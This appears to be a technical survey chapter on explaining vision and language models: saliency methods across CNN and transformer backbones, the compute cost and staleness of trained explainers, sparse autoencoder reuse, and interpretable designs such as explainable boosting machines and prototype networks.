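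*Sparks of Explainability: Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models* (Fel, 2024) proposes a measure of explanation quality inspired by algorithmic stability, the idea that a learning procedure should give nearly the same result when its training examples change slightly. Stability is desirable, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. An edge detector's map, for example, stays the same after retraining because it doesn't depend on the model.

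Data can also change gradually after a model goes into use, which researchers call concept drift. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how quickly stored explanations go out of date when developers keep updating the model. They studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the outcome, such as a higher income that would get a loan approved. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 artificial examples, generated explanations designed to survive some change in the model, and then updated the model with 2,000 more examples. The table shows how many of the stored explanations still led to the promised outcome:

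| Data stream | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | 29% | 35% |
| Sine | 75% | 71% |
| SEA | 100% | 99% |

Small corrections kept at least 95% of the explanations valid in every case. On the Rotating Hyperplane stream with the decision tree, 200 rounds of corrections took about 2.4 to 2.8 seconds, while generating new explanations once with the original method took 8.4 seconds. A much simpler generator took 0.05 seconds for eight rounds, but its explanations were less typical of the recent data.

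A heat map comes with no such guarantee, so nobody can count how many stored maps have expired, but an auditor still needs to know which version of the model produced each one. If the data drift and nobody updates the model, the old maps remain as accurate as they were. The saliency method may still need retesting, because a test on clean photographs is weak evidence of how it handles noisy ones. Users of expected gradients may also have to replace their baseline examples.

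### What each method needs from the architecture

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers update each token using a weighted sum over other tokens. The original design, ViT, also has a class token that collects information from the patches and is used to make the prediction. Among newer designs, Swin computes attention only within small windows, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax in its attention layers with a linear formula that needs less computation.

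| Method family | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Gradient methods | Gradients that vary smoothly |
| Grad-CAM and its variants | A late grid of features whose cells still match places in the picture |
| Attention rollout | Softmax attention among all tokens, and a class token |
| LRP | A rule for every type of layer |
| Perturbation methods | Only the model's output |

Attention rollout traces how information could flow from the patches to the class token. It starts with R₀ = I, the identity matrix, and updates it at each layer *l*:

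Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁,

where Aₗ holds the attention weights of that layer, averaged over its parallel attention heads. Adding I accounts for the skip connection around the layer. The final map is the class token's row. For example, if a one-layer network has two patches and its class token gives weights of 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to the first patch and 0.2 to the second, rollout scores the patches 0.3 and 0.1. The formula doesn't contain the logit, so it gives the same map whichever class the user asks about.

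The formula does not work on Swin, so a researcher would have to invent a different method to trace attention through it. Swin has no class token, so there is no row to use as the map, and each attention matrix covers only one window. Swin also merges neighbouring patches between stages, which changes the number of tokens.

### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether methods that work on ResNet-50 also work on seven transformer-based backbones. One of their measures, the pointing game, counts how often a saliency map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. The objects were mostly large and central, so a random pixel already scored about 0.61.

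| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Attention rollout | undefined | 0.64 | undefined | undefined |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Across pairs of backbones, the correlation between rankings of the methods averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

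Grad-CAM still runs on EfficientViT-B2, whose final grid is 7 by 7 cells, like Swin's. But its features vary much less across the grid: the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean was 0.29, compared with 0.56 for Swin. Nishankar and colleagues explain that linear attention lets every cell draw on the whole picture, so the brightest cell need not correspond to the object. That can't be the whole explanation, because tokens in ViT-B/16 also draw on the whole picture, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there. The low variation is a more specific clue, though the researchers measured it on only 20 pictures.

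Grad-CAM got a perfect pointing score of 1.00 on Swin-B, but only 51% of its heat lay within the object's outline. On EfficientViT-B2 the share was 27%, compared with the 18% expected from a random map. The benchmark's faithfulness test, which compared the scores with the effect of hiding pixels, was too noisy to separate the methods. The backbones also ranged from about 9 to 88 million weights, which may account for some of the differences.

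A method may need adapting to a new backbone even if it runs. ViT-B/16 makes its prediction from the class token alone, so the logit has no gradient with respect to the final patch tokens, and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer. Two implementations of Grad-CAM had average instability scores of 1.94 and 0.27 on this network, and the researchers attributed the difference to software and layer choice.

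### Four rules in place of one per architecture

AttnLRP extends LRP to standard attention. When a layer multiplies attention weights by token values, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. It uses a local linear approximation to pass relevance back through the softmax. AttnLRP has no rules for the attention in Swin, EfficientViT and other newer designs.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, avoid writing new rules for each design by breaking the networks down into four types of operation:

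- For linear maps, such as layers of weights, relevance goes to the inputs in proportion to their contributions, with extra emphasis on positive weights.
- For products of two quantities that both depend on the picture, the method holds one fixed and sends all the relevance through the other. In attention, it holds the attention weights fixed.
- For normalisation and gating, the method treats the divisor or gate as a constant.
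- For rearrangements, such as dividing tokens into windows, each token's relevance follows it back to its old position.

Each rule is meant to preserve the total relevance, as in the original LRP, so a developer can cover a new backbone just by assigning each of its modules to one of the four types.

The normalisation rule prevents an error that is hard to notice. For example, x₁/(x₁ + x₂) equals 0.75 at the point (3, 1), but input times gradient gives scores of 3/16 and −3/16, which add up to 0. The rule holds the divisor fixed at 4, which gives scores of 0.75 and 0. These add up to the output only because the rule leaves out the inputs' effect on the divisor, so x₂ scores 0 even though raising it would lower the output.

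Without those rules, AttnLRP's total relevance was zero on four of five backbones and about three times the logit on Swin-B. Its maps still scored 0.80 to 0.98 in the pointing game, so checking only whether they highlighted the object would not have revealed the problem. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP scored 0.97 and Grad-CAM scored 0.55, and HiLRP also correlated better with estimated Shapley values (0.417 against 0.077). On Swin and PVT-v2, another transformer, the two methods were too close to separate on the 50 pictures tested.

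HiLRP preserves the total relevance between tokens, but not all the way to the pixels, where the scores added up to only 13 to 77% of the logit, depending on the backbone. People have to choose how much to emphasize positive weights, and on EfficientViT-B2 this setting affects both the total and the look of the map. MobileViT-v2 contains operations outside the four types, and state-space models, which mix tokens without attention, would need a fifth rule. The HiLRP paper attributes Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to a missing final feature map, but the benchmark by the same lead author found that the map was present.

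Assigning the types can also go wrong. In one widely used software library, some normalisation layers bypassed the new rule, so the total relevance became zero without any error message. The researchers added a check that stops the program when this happens.

### Upkeep of built-in models

Retraining a built-in model also updates its explanation, but people still have to check that the parts mean what their names or pictures suggest.

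In a prototype model, each prototype is a list of numbers that developers set equal to the features of a patch of a training image, a step called projection. Suppose they project a prototype onto a patch showing a bird's wing, with features (1, 0). If retraining changes the patch's features to (0.6, 0.8), the stored prototype no longer matches the wing that users see next to it. The developers then have to project the prototype again, and the closest patch may now show a branch instead of a wing.

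Concept labels describe the pictures, not the network, so developers can reuse them after changing the weights or the backbone. In a concept bottleneck, the labels also determine which output stands for wing colour, so the outputs keep their names after retraining. New data can require new concepts. If a new species differs from the others only in leg colour and nobody has labelled leg colour, experts have to add that concept and label pictures for it. They may also have to revise old labels if the meaning of a term such as "long beak" has changed.

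After each retraining, someone should compare the predicted concepts with labels on pictures held out of training. The model may still predict species correctly even if its "wing colour" output has come to depend on the background. Overwriting that output shows whether the model uses it, but not whether it still measures wing colour.

A new backbone needs more work, since developers have to attach the concept layer or prototypes to it and train the model again. Post-hoc methods have an advantage when someone else supplies the network. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues point out that their method can explain published networks without changing them, whereas an interpretable transformer design requires retraining the backbone.

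Models built to be interpretable have Rashomon sets too. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set, and that their interpretable design constrains the set during training. But a smaller set can still contain many models. For example, two equally accurate concept bottlenecks might give different weights to wing colour and beak shape, and each model's explanation would correctly show its own weights. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list the complete Rashomon set for decision trees and for generalised additive models, which add up separate functions of the inputs, but can only sample it for neural networks.

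## What does a trained explainer cost for each model?

A trained explainer is made for only one target model, so developers need a good reason to use one, usually speed. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, imagine a text classifier whose training takes a million forward and a million backward passes. Integrated gradients with 20 steps uses 40 passes per explanation, so 50,000 explanations take as much computing as the training. Sampled Shapley values for a text of 512 tokens need 10,240 passes per explanation, so they reach that total after about 195 explanations. A trained explainer needs only one pass per explanation.

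### How an explainer network learns

The simplest way to train an explainer is to have it imitate an existing method. Schwarzenberg and colleagues computed saliency maps with a slow method, then trained a copy of the classifier's encoder, with a new output layer, to predict the same score for each token. Such a network cannot be more faithful than the method it copies, and its accuracy on new texts is not guaranteed. In one film review, it gave the word "tormented" a strongly negative score that integrated gradients had not given. The researchers suspect that the network had learned what such words usually contribute, and that this outweighed the specifics of the review.

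Masking networks learn from the target model's responses. The network outputs a mask for each picture, and training favours small masks that leave enough of the picture visible to preserve the target's prediction. Learning to Explain, a 2018 method by Chen and colleagues, trains one network to select a fixed number of input features and another to reproduce the target's output from those features alone.

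Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output Shapley values without ever computing the true values. The target may react badly to hidden inputs, so developers usually begin by fine-tuning a copy of it. This copy, the surrogate *g*, learns to give the target's normal output even when parts of the input are missing. The explainer then proposes a score φᵢ for each input, and training reduces the error

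( g(x_S) − g(x_∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ )²

for randomly drawn sets S of visible inputs. Here g(x_S) is the surrogate's output with only S visible, and g(x_∅) is its output with everything hidden. The scores must also add up to g(x) − g(x_∅). Very small and very large sets get more weight, following a formula that makes the Shapley values the best possible answer.

The earlier example of two redundant inputs, either of which raises the output from 0 to 1, shows why this works. If only the first input is visible, the error is (1 − φ₁)², and if only the second is visible, it is (1 − φ₂)². The scores must add up to 1. Giving all the credit to one input makes the total error 1, while giving each input 1/2 makes it 0.5, the lowest possible value. These equal scores are also the correct Shapley values. They are Shapley values of the surrogate, so they describe the target only as well as the surrogate does.

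FastSHAP was orders of magnitude faster than earlier estimators on tables and pictures, but it can be hard to train on language models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt with an explainer based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Two language models had to share the graphics memory, so only one text and 32 masked versions of it fit at a time. Training was unstable and took three days on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

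### Training on the test scores

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) introduced AHA, which trains an explainer directly on deletion and insertion scores. These scores come from hiding or revealing parts of a picture in ranked order, and they depend only on that order. Raising a region's importance value from 0.31 to 0.32 changes neither score unless the region overtakes another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes training difficult.

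AHA therefore uses soft ranks during training. If a region counts as 70% first and 30% second, for example, the first deletion step hides 70% of it. A small change in the region's score then slightly changes the picture, the target's output and the training error. To limit computation, AHA ranks grid squares instead of single pixels and tests 16 steps of the deletion and insertion curves. The grid varies at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 squares, which makes the explainer less likely to learn tiny patterns that merely disrupt the target's output.

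The target model in the main experiment was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The table compares AHA with several methods that need no training. TIS and ViT-CX measure the effect of patches on the output, MDA searches for the best patch order for each picture separately, and LeGrad uses gradients of the attention layers.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
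|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.860 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |

AHA had an advantage on these two scores because it had trained on them. It still came first on ROAD, a related test that fills the holes less abruptly, with 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS. It came slightly behind MDA on MAS, a test that also takes the size of the scores into account. All these tests hide parts of the picture, so they share some weaknesses.

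AHA's maps also follow object outlines closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the explainer takes its image features from DINOv3, a large image network that Schinagl and colleagues kept frozen. The outlines come from those features and may have little to do with the target model.

### Explanations that give away the label

An explainer can score well by classifying the input itself and encoding the answer in its explanation. Suppose an explainer keeps one patch of each picture, and a second network names the animal from that patch. If the two train together, the explainer can always keep the top left patch for cats and the bottom right patch for dogs. The second network learns this code and names the right animal even when the patch shows only grass.

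*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that popular methods that train the explainer and the predictor together let the explainer encode the label in its choice of which parts of the input to show. REAL-X prevents this by training the predictor separately, on randomly chosen parts of the input. The predictor sees top left patches from both cats and dogs, so it can't learn to treat a patch's position as a code for the label. The paper also introduced EVAL-X, which uses a predictor trained this way to detect such codes in other explainers' output.

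FastSHAP and AHA avoid this collusion because the network that scores their explanations stays fixed while the explainer trains. The explainer can still learn to highlight whatever usually matters for a label. If it recognises sunglasses, for example, it may highlight the lenses whether or not they mattered to this target in this picture.

### Break-even for one model

For one target model, the total cost of *n* explanations is

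C(n) = T + n · c,

where T is the cost of training the explainer and c is the cost of running it once. A method that needs no training costs n · d, where d is its cost per explanation. The trained explainer becomes cheaper after

n* = T / (d − c)

explanations. If d is no larger than c, it never does.

Training AHA for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours. TIS takes 1.167 seconds per map and AHA takes 0.016, so AHA makes up for its training time after about 14,070 maps. Compared with MDA, which is much slower, this takes about 1,190 maps, and compared with ViT-CX, about 19,190. Grad-CAM and LeGrad produce each map faster than AHA, so only better maps could justify the training.

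Schinagl and colleagues report these figures in elapsed hours. Training used four GPUs at once, for a total of 18 GPU-hours, while each map used only one. Measured in GPU-hours, the explainer breaks even after roughly 56,300 maps against TIS and 4,750 against MDA. These counts are approximate because the training and the timing ran on different types of GPU. Using 8 steps instead of 16 cuts the training to about 2 hours with a small loss of quality, which lowers the break-even points by more than half.

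Explainers that learn by imitation need target maps from a slower method, and the compute this takes is easy to overlook. Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained one explainer in under seven hours, but first they used over 600 GPU-hours to compute sampled Shapley values for just under 100,000 training texts. Computing *m* target maps takes as much compute as explaining *m* inputs with the slow method, so the explainer can't save compute overall until it has produced more than *m* explanations, unless someone needed the target maps anyway.

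### Ten versions of the model

If developers release ten versions of ViT-B/16 and train a new AHA explainer for each, the training takes 180 GPU-hours. Each version has to reach break-even separately, because explanations of version three do nothing to repay the explainer for version four. The same 100,000 explanations can therefore favour either approach:

| 100,000 explanations | AHA | TIS | MDA |
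|---|---|---|---|
| All of one version | 18.4 GPU-hours | 32.4 GPU-hours | 379 GPU-hours |
| 10,000 of each of ten versions | 180.4 GPU-hours | 32.4 GPU-hours | 379 GPU-hours |

Developers could try to save money by keeping the old explainer when they fine-tune a model. Schinagl and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on pictures in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The new model recognised 100% of the sunglasses pictures with circles, evidently by relying on the circle. In their example, the explainer trained on the original model highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses and missed the circle.

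AHA generates a map without using the target model, unless it does extra work. Its only inputs are the image and a class, so it gives the same map for any two models that predict the same class. An outdated explainer will therefore keep producing plausible maps of a model that is no longer in use, without any error message.

The extra refinement briefly retrains the explainer on the picture being explained, using the current model's responses. Refining for up to five steps gradually moved the heat to the white circle. But just three steps raise the time per map to 0.547 seconds and the number of maps needed to break even with TIS to about 26,130.

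Old explainers did better when reused between two ordinary models. An explainer trained for ViT-B/32 had an insertion score minus deletion score of 0.650 when applied to the related ViT-B/16, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained for ViT-B/16. Three steps of refinement raised the reused explainer's score to 0.739. However, both models were trained on ordinary photographs, and the test included only pictures they classified correctly, so they probably relied on much the same evidence. An auditor most needs the explainer to reflect a difference between models when the new model has learned a new shortcut.

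An explainer that runs without the target model automatically fails the random-weights test from the third section, so researchers have to train another explainer on the randomised model to check it. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, list this as a limitation of their explainer for time series such as heart recordings. Their explainer was about 1,000 times faster than the calculation it replaced, which took 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. However, the correlation between a region's score and the measured effect of replacing that region fell from 0.872 to 0.556.

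### What carries over to the next model

Some of the work of explaining a model does not involve the model. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) measured that work separately for several methods that explain predictions through named concepts.

The paper's own method, also called Hide and Seek, relies on SigLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. To test whether a face classifier relies on smiling, the method uses SigLIP to find 50 pictures of smiling people and locate the patches that match the concept. It then hides those patches and records how much the classifier's output changes. Only this last step runs the classifier, so the earlier results can be reused for other classifiers. But TCAV finds its concept directions in the activations of the model being explained. The third method, PCBM, trains a concept bottleneck to imitate that model's predictions, using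 features from a separate image network.

The times below are for two face classification tasks on an A100. The last column adds one reusable part to ten model-specific ones.

| Method | Reusable | Again for each model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 232.0 s | 6.0 s | 292 s |
| TCAV | none | 349.5 s | 3,495 s |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 844.7 s | 391.7 s | 4,762 s |
| PCBM with CLIP | 516.6 s | 348.1 s | 3,998 s |
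| PCBM with ResNet-18 | 615.2 s | 347.3 s | 4,088 s |

TCAV takes less computing time than PCBM with SigLIP for any number of models because it needs less for each one, even though none of its work carries over between models and about two thirds of PCBM's does. These figures cover only computing time. TCAV users can also reuse their labelled concept pictures, which may have cost far more than six minutes of GPU time.

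Hide and Seek takes little work for each model only if the pictures and concepts stay the same, and it applies only to concepts that occupy part of the picture, which excludes lighting, for example. On a ResNet-18 trained on faces, its scores correlated at 0.615 with reference values, compared with 0.319 for TCAV and at most 0.208 for PCBM. Tokas and colleagues also computed the reference values by hiding concepts, which may favour their method, and they ran another experiment to address this.

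### Sharing layers with the target

An explainer can also save computation by reusing what the target has already computed. FastSHAP and its version for vision transformers, ViT-Shapley, train a surrogate about as large as the target and then a slightly larger explainer. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) introduces AutoGnothi, which keeps the target frozen and attaches a narrow side network. At each layer, the side network takes the target's activations as input and processes them with layers an eighth as wide, for instance 96 numbers per token instead of 768.

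| For ViT-base on ImageNette | ViT-Shapley | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to train for the explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Graphics memory to train the explainer | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
| Time for a prediction and its explanation | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.812 | 0.795 |

The savings are clear, but the scores are weak evidence of which explanations are better. ImageNette is an easy ten-class image dataset, and even a random order of patches had an insertion score of 0.958.

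The side network can't lower the target's accuracy because it doesn't alter the target. Training one network for both jobs reduced accuracy by 4.0% and also made the explanations worse. The two tasks often pulled the shared weights in opposite directions. Training only a small explanation head on the frozen target preserved accuracy but gave similarly poor explanations.

By the computation-path test, AutoGnothi is a post-hoc explainer, because deleting its side network leaves every prediction unchanged. *Gnothi Seauton* nevertheless calls the combined network "self-interpretable". AutoGnothi takes little compute, but developers still have to train its side network again for each target. Sharing layers may even make an old side network harder to reuse than a separate explainer like AHA's, because the side network's inputs are activations that retraining can rearrange.

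### Sparse autoencoders

The trained explainers so far produce scores for an input or a concept. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers mostly train on language models, instead turn activations into features. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses one to find differences between language models, gives the standard form:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where x is the list of activations, f the list of features and x̂ the reconstruction. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero, either through a penalty or by retaining only the *k* largest. If the activations are (3, 4), an autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two active features, with strengths 3 and 4. One that has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs a single feature with strength 5. People then read texts that activate a feature strongly and try to say what they have in common.

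Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, who build a rival kind of model, object that a feature may help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the model's computation. Researchers can test part of this by replacing the original activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced this loss in prediction quality by 20 to 50% by adding a short final phase of training on the model's outputs, which used only a few percent of the usual training text.

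The computing needed to train an explainer varies enormously. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used tiny autoencoders with 256 features that trained in a few seconds. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one autoencoder for a language model took around 24 hours to train on an A100. An autoencoder normally covers one place in the network, so covering 30 layers at that rate would take about 30 GPU-days. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Other model families need their own autoencoders, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates separate ones for Gemma 2, its successor, Llama and Qwen.

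### The same activations, different features

Even when the model being explained stays the same, training an autoencoder twice gives two different sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

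The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others contribute little individually and tend to respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, they also cover much the same part of the activation space each time, even though the individual features differ.

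*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests how much of an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another, can be recovered using features from an autoencoder trained with a different random seed. Replacing each original feature with a single feature from the other autoencoder recovered about 25% of the graph, and using combinations of up to 32 features recovered 57%. An explanation that depends on individual named features is therefore less reproducible than the activations it describes.

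### Reusing an autoencoder after the model changes

A fine-tuned model may not need a new autoencoder. *SAEPO* (2026) applies an autoencoder trained for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without changing the autoencoder. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 features most often active before the reinforcement learning were still in the top 1,000 afterward.

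Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights, can do more damage, depending on how developers choose the weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B to versions of the model with half their weights removed. The reconstruction missed 1.1% of the variation in the original model's activations. It missed 2.4% after pruning with Wanda, a method that takes activations into account, and 7.7% after pruning that removed the smallest weights. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) suggests pruning the old autoencoder along with the model, which takes less compute than training a new one.

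A trained explainer can't always be reused across long stretches of training. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an autoencoder fitted to the final output weights of a small language model failed on early versions of the same weights. Training a new autoencoder for each version avoids this failure, but feature numbers then don't correspond from one autoencoder to the next. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) therefore trains one autoencoder on activations pooled from the base model and all its later versions. This makes the versions comparable, but developers need all of them before they can start training the autoencoder.

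High overlap between old features is also weak evidence about new ones. An autoencoder trained only on the base model has no dedicated feature for something the model learned later. It can spread the new pattern over existing features or leave it in the reconstruction error, much as the old AHA explainer highlighted sunglasses and missed the white circle. Developers who reuse an autoencoder should therefore check its error on inputs where they expect the model's behaviour to have changed, as well as its average error.

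## How do models built to be interpretable produce their explanations?

A trained explainer can go out of date because the target model runs without it. Additive models, prototype networks, concept bottlenecks and B-cos networks instead compute their output from the explanation itself, though most make only part of the computation readable. Training with masked inputs is a looser approach that leaves the network's structure unchanged and makes one kind of test on it more reliable.

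### Additive models

An additive model has a separate curve for every input feature. To make a prediction, it reads one value off each curve and adds them up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and fᵢ is the curve for feature *i*. The link function g adapts the formula to the task; for a yes-or-no outcome, the sum on the right is a logit. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line. The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced the general form in the 1980s, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) recounts.

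Suppose such a model estimates a patient's risk of dying. The constant is −2, and the curves give +1.0 for the patient's age, +0.5 for low blood oxygen and −0.3 for asthma. The sum is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. These four numbers are the whole calculation. A doctor who reads them would notice that asthma lowers the estimated risk, which is the misleading pattern in the pneumonia data from the first section. A developer could then set the asthma curve to zero.

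The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds its curves from many small decision trees. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the training:

1. Divide the range of each feature into bins, such as age groups.
2. Train a shallow tree that uses only the first feature, multiply its predictions by a low learning rate, and make the result the start of that feature's curve.
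3. Train a tree on the second feature to predict the errors that remain, add its scaled-down predictions to the second curve, and continue through all the features, many times over.

Each tree uses a single feature, so all the trees for a given feature add up to one curve with flat steps. The final curves are averages over several EBMs, each trained on a different subsample of the data.

The low learning rate matters when features are correlated. If two features are always equal and the rate is 0.1, the first feature's tree removes 10% of the error, the second's removes 10% of the remaining 90%, and they continue to alternate. The effect ends up split 53% to 47% between their two curves. With a rate of 1, the first feature would get all of it. Splitting the effect makes the curves less arbitrary, but it is a convention and doesn't show which feature actually affects the outcome.

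Adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another would not change any prediction, so an EBM shifts every curve to average zero over the training data and moves the difference into the constant. A value of +0.5 then means half a point above the average patient. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that the additive structure also connects the model to Shapley values. When a model has only single-feature curves, revealing a feature changes the sum by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are revealed. If hiding a feature means averaging over the training data, the curve's value is therefore the feature's exact Shapley value, and there is no need to sample thousands of feature combinations.

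Some effects depend on two features together, so EBMs can add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) in a second round of training. Such a term could hide an effect that belongs to only one of the features. For example, a term for smoking and asthma might add 2 for every smoker, with or without asthma. A step called purification moves this amount to the curve for smoking, and *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes the step as crucial.

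Users see a plot of each curve. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) shows one from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, with a measure of blood oxygenation on the horizontal axis and its effect on the predicted risk on the vertical axis. A second plot shows how many patients had each value, so readers can see where the curve is based on little data.

An additive model's whole calculation is visible, but it can be too large for a reader to follow, since 100 features have 4,950 possible pairs. Gao and colleagues describe neural versions that replace each feature's trees with a small neural network. People can't interpret the network's weights, but because it has only one input, a plot of its output shows everything it does.

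The design requires features that are meaningful on their own. A colour photograph at ResNet-50's input size would need 150,528 curves, and a sum of single-pixel curves cannot detect even an edge, which depends on how neighbouring pixels compare. Designers of interpretable image models therefore usually keep a deep network and try to make its later steps, or a summary of all its steps, readable.

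### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with stored patches of training pictures, called prototypes. An ordinary convolutional network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, first turns the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers for each cell. Each prototype is a list of the same length. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all.

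For prototype pⱼ, the network measures the squared distance to every cell z and converts the smallest one into a similarity score:

sⱼ = max over cells z of log( (‖z − pⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖z − pⱼ‖² + ε) ).

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0 gives a score of 9.21, 0.1 gives 2.40, and 1 gives 0.69. Only the best-matching cell counts, so a wing gets the same score wherever it appears. The logit for class *c* is a weighted sum of the scores:

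Y^c = Σⱼ wⱼ^c sⱼ.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored woodpecker head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. With weights of 1, the two matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker logit. The user sees both stored patches, a box around each matching part of the new picture, the similarity scores and the weights. To draw each box, the software stretches a 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the picture and encloses the top 5% of values.

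Training has three stages, which developers can repeat:

1. **Learning the features.** Developers train the backbone and the prototypes together while keeping the final weights fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. Besides the classification error, the loss contains a term that pulls at least one patch of every picture towards a prototype of its own class and another that pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes.
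2. **Projection.** Each prototype moves to the nearest patch among the training pictures of its class. If a prototype is (0.9, 0.2) and the candidates are a wing at (1, 0) and a tail at (0.6, 0.6), the squared distances are 0.05 and 0.25, so the prototype becomes (1, 0) and the user sees the wing.
3. **Adjusting the final weights.** With everything else frozen, developers retrain the last layer and push the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero. The model then relies less on arguments such as "this is a sparrow because it lacks a crow's beak".

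Projection gives each prototype a picture, but it also changes the model. Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot alter a sufficiently confident prediction if the prototypes move only a little. In their simplified setting, with *m* prototypes per class, the correct class's logit can fall by at most

Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and a rival's can rise by as much, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and limits how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes, Δ is always more than 6.9, however small δ is. The proof therefore covers only pictures on which the top class leads by about 14 or more. In practice, according to Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, projection can make the model worse early in training, but its performance stabilises later.

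Willard and colleagues divide ProtoPNet and its successors into a backbone, a layer of prototypes and a final step that turns similarities into a class. Successors change one or more of these parts. ProtoTree uses the similarities to choose a path through a decision tree, and ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype. ProtoConcept represents each prototype with all the training patches within a certain distance, so users can look for what several examples have in common. Many successors also measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature lists instead of the distance between them.

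Another change is meant to stop prototypes from duplicating one another. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class together, so all of a species' prototypes may end up matching its head. Their method keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to one another in feature space, so they cannot become identical. Such prototypes could still match the same part of the body, so the method also penalises prototypes that respond to the same place in the picture.

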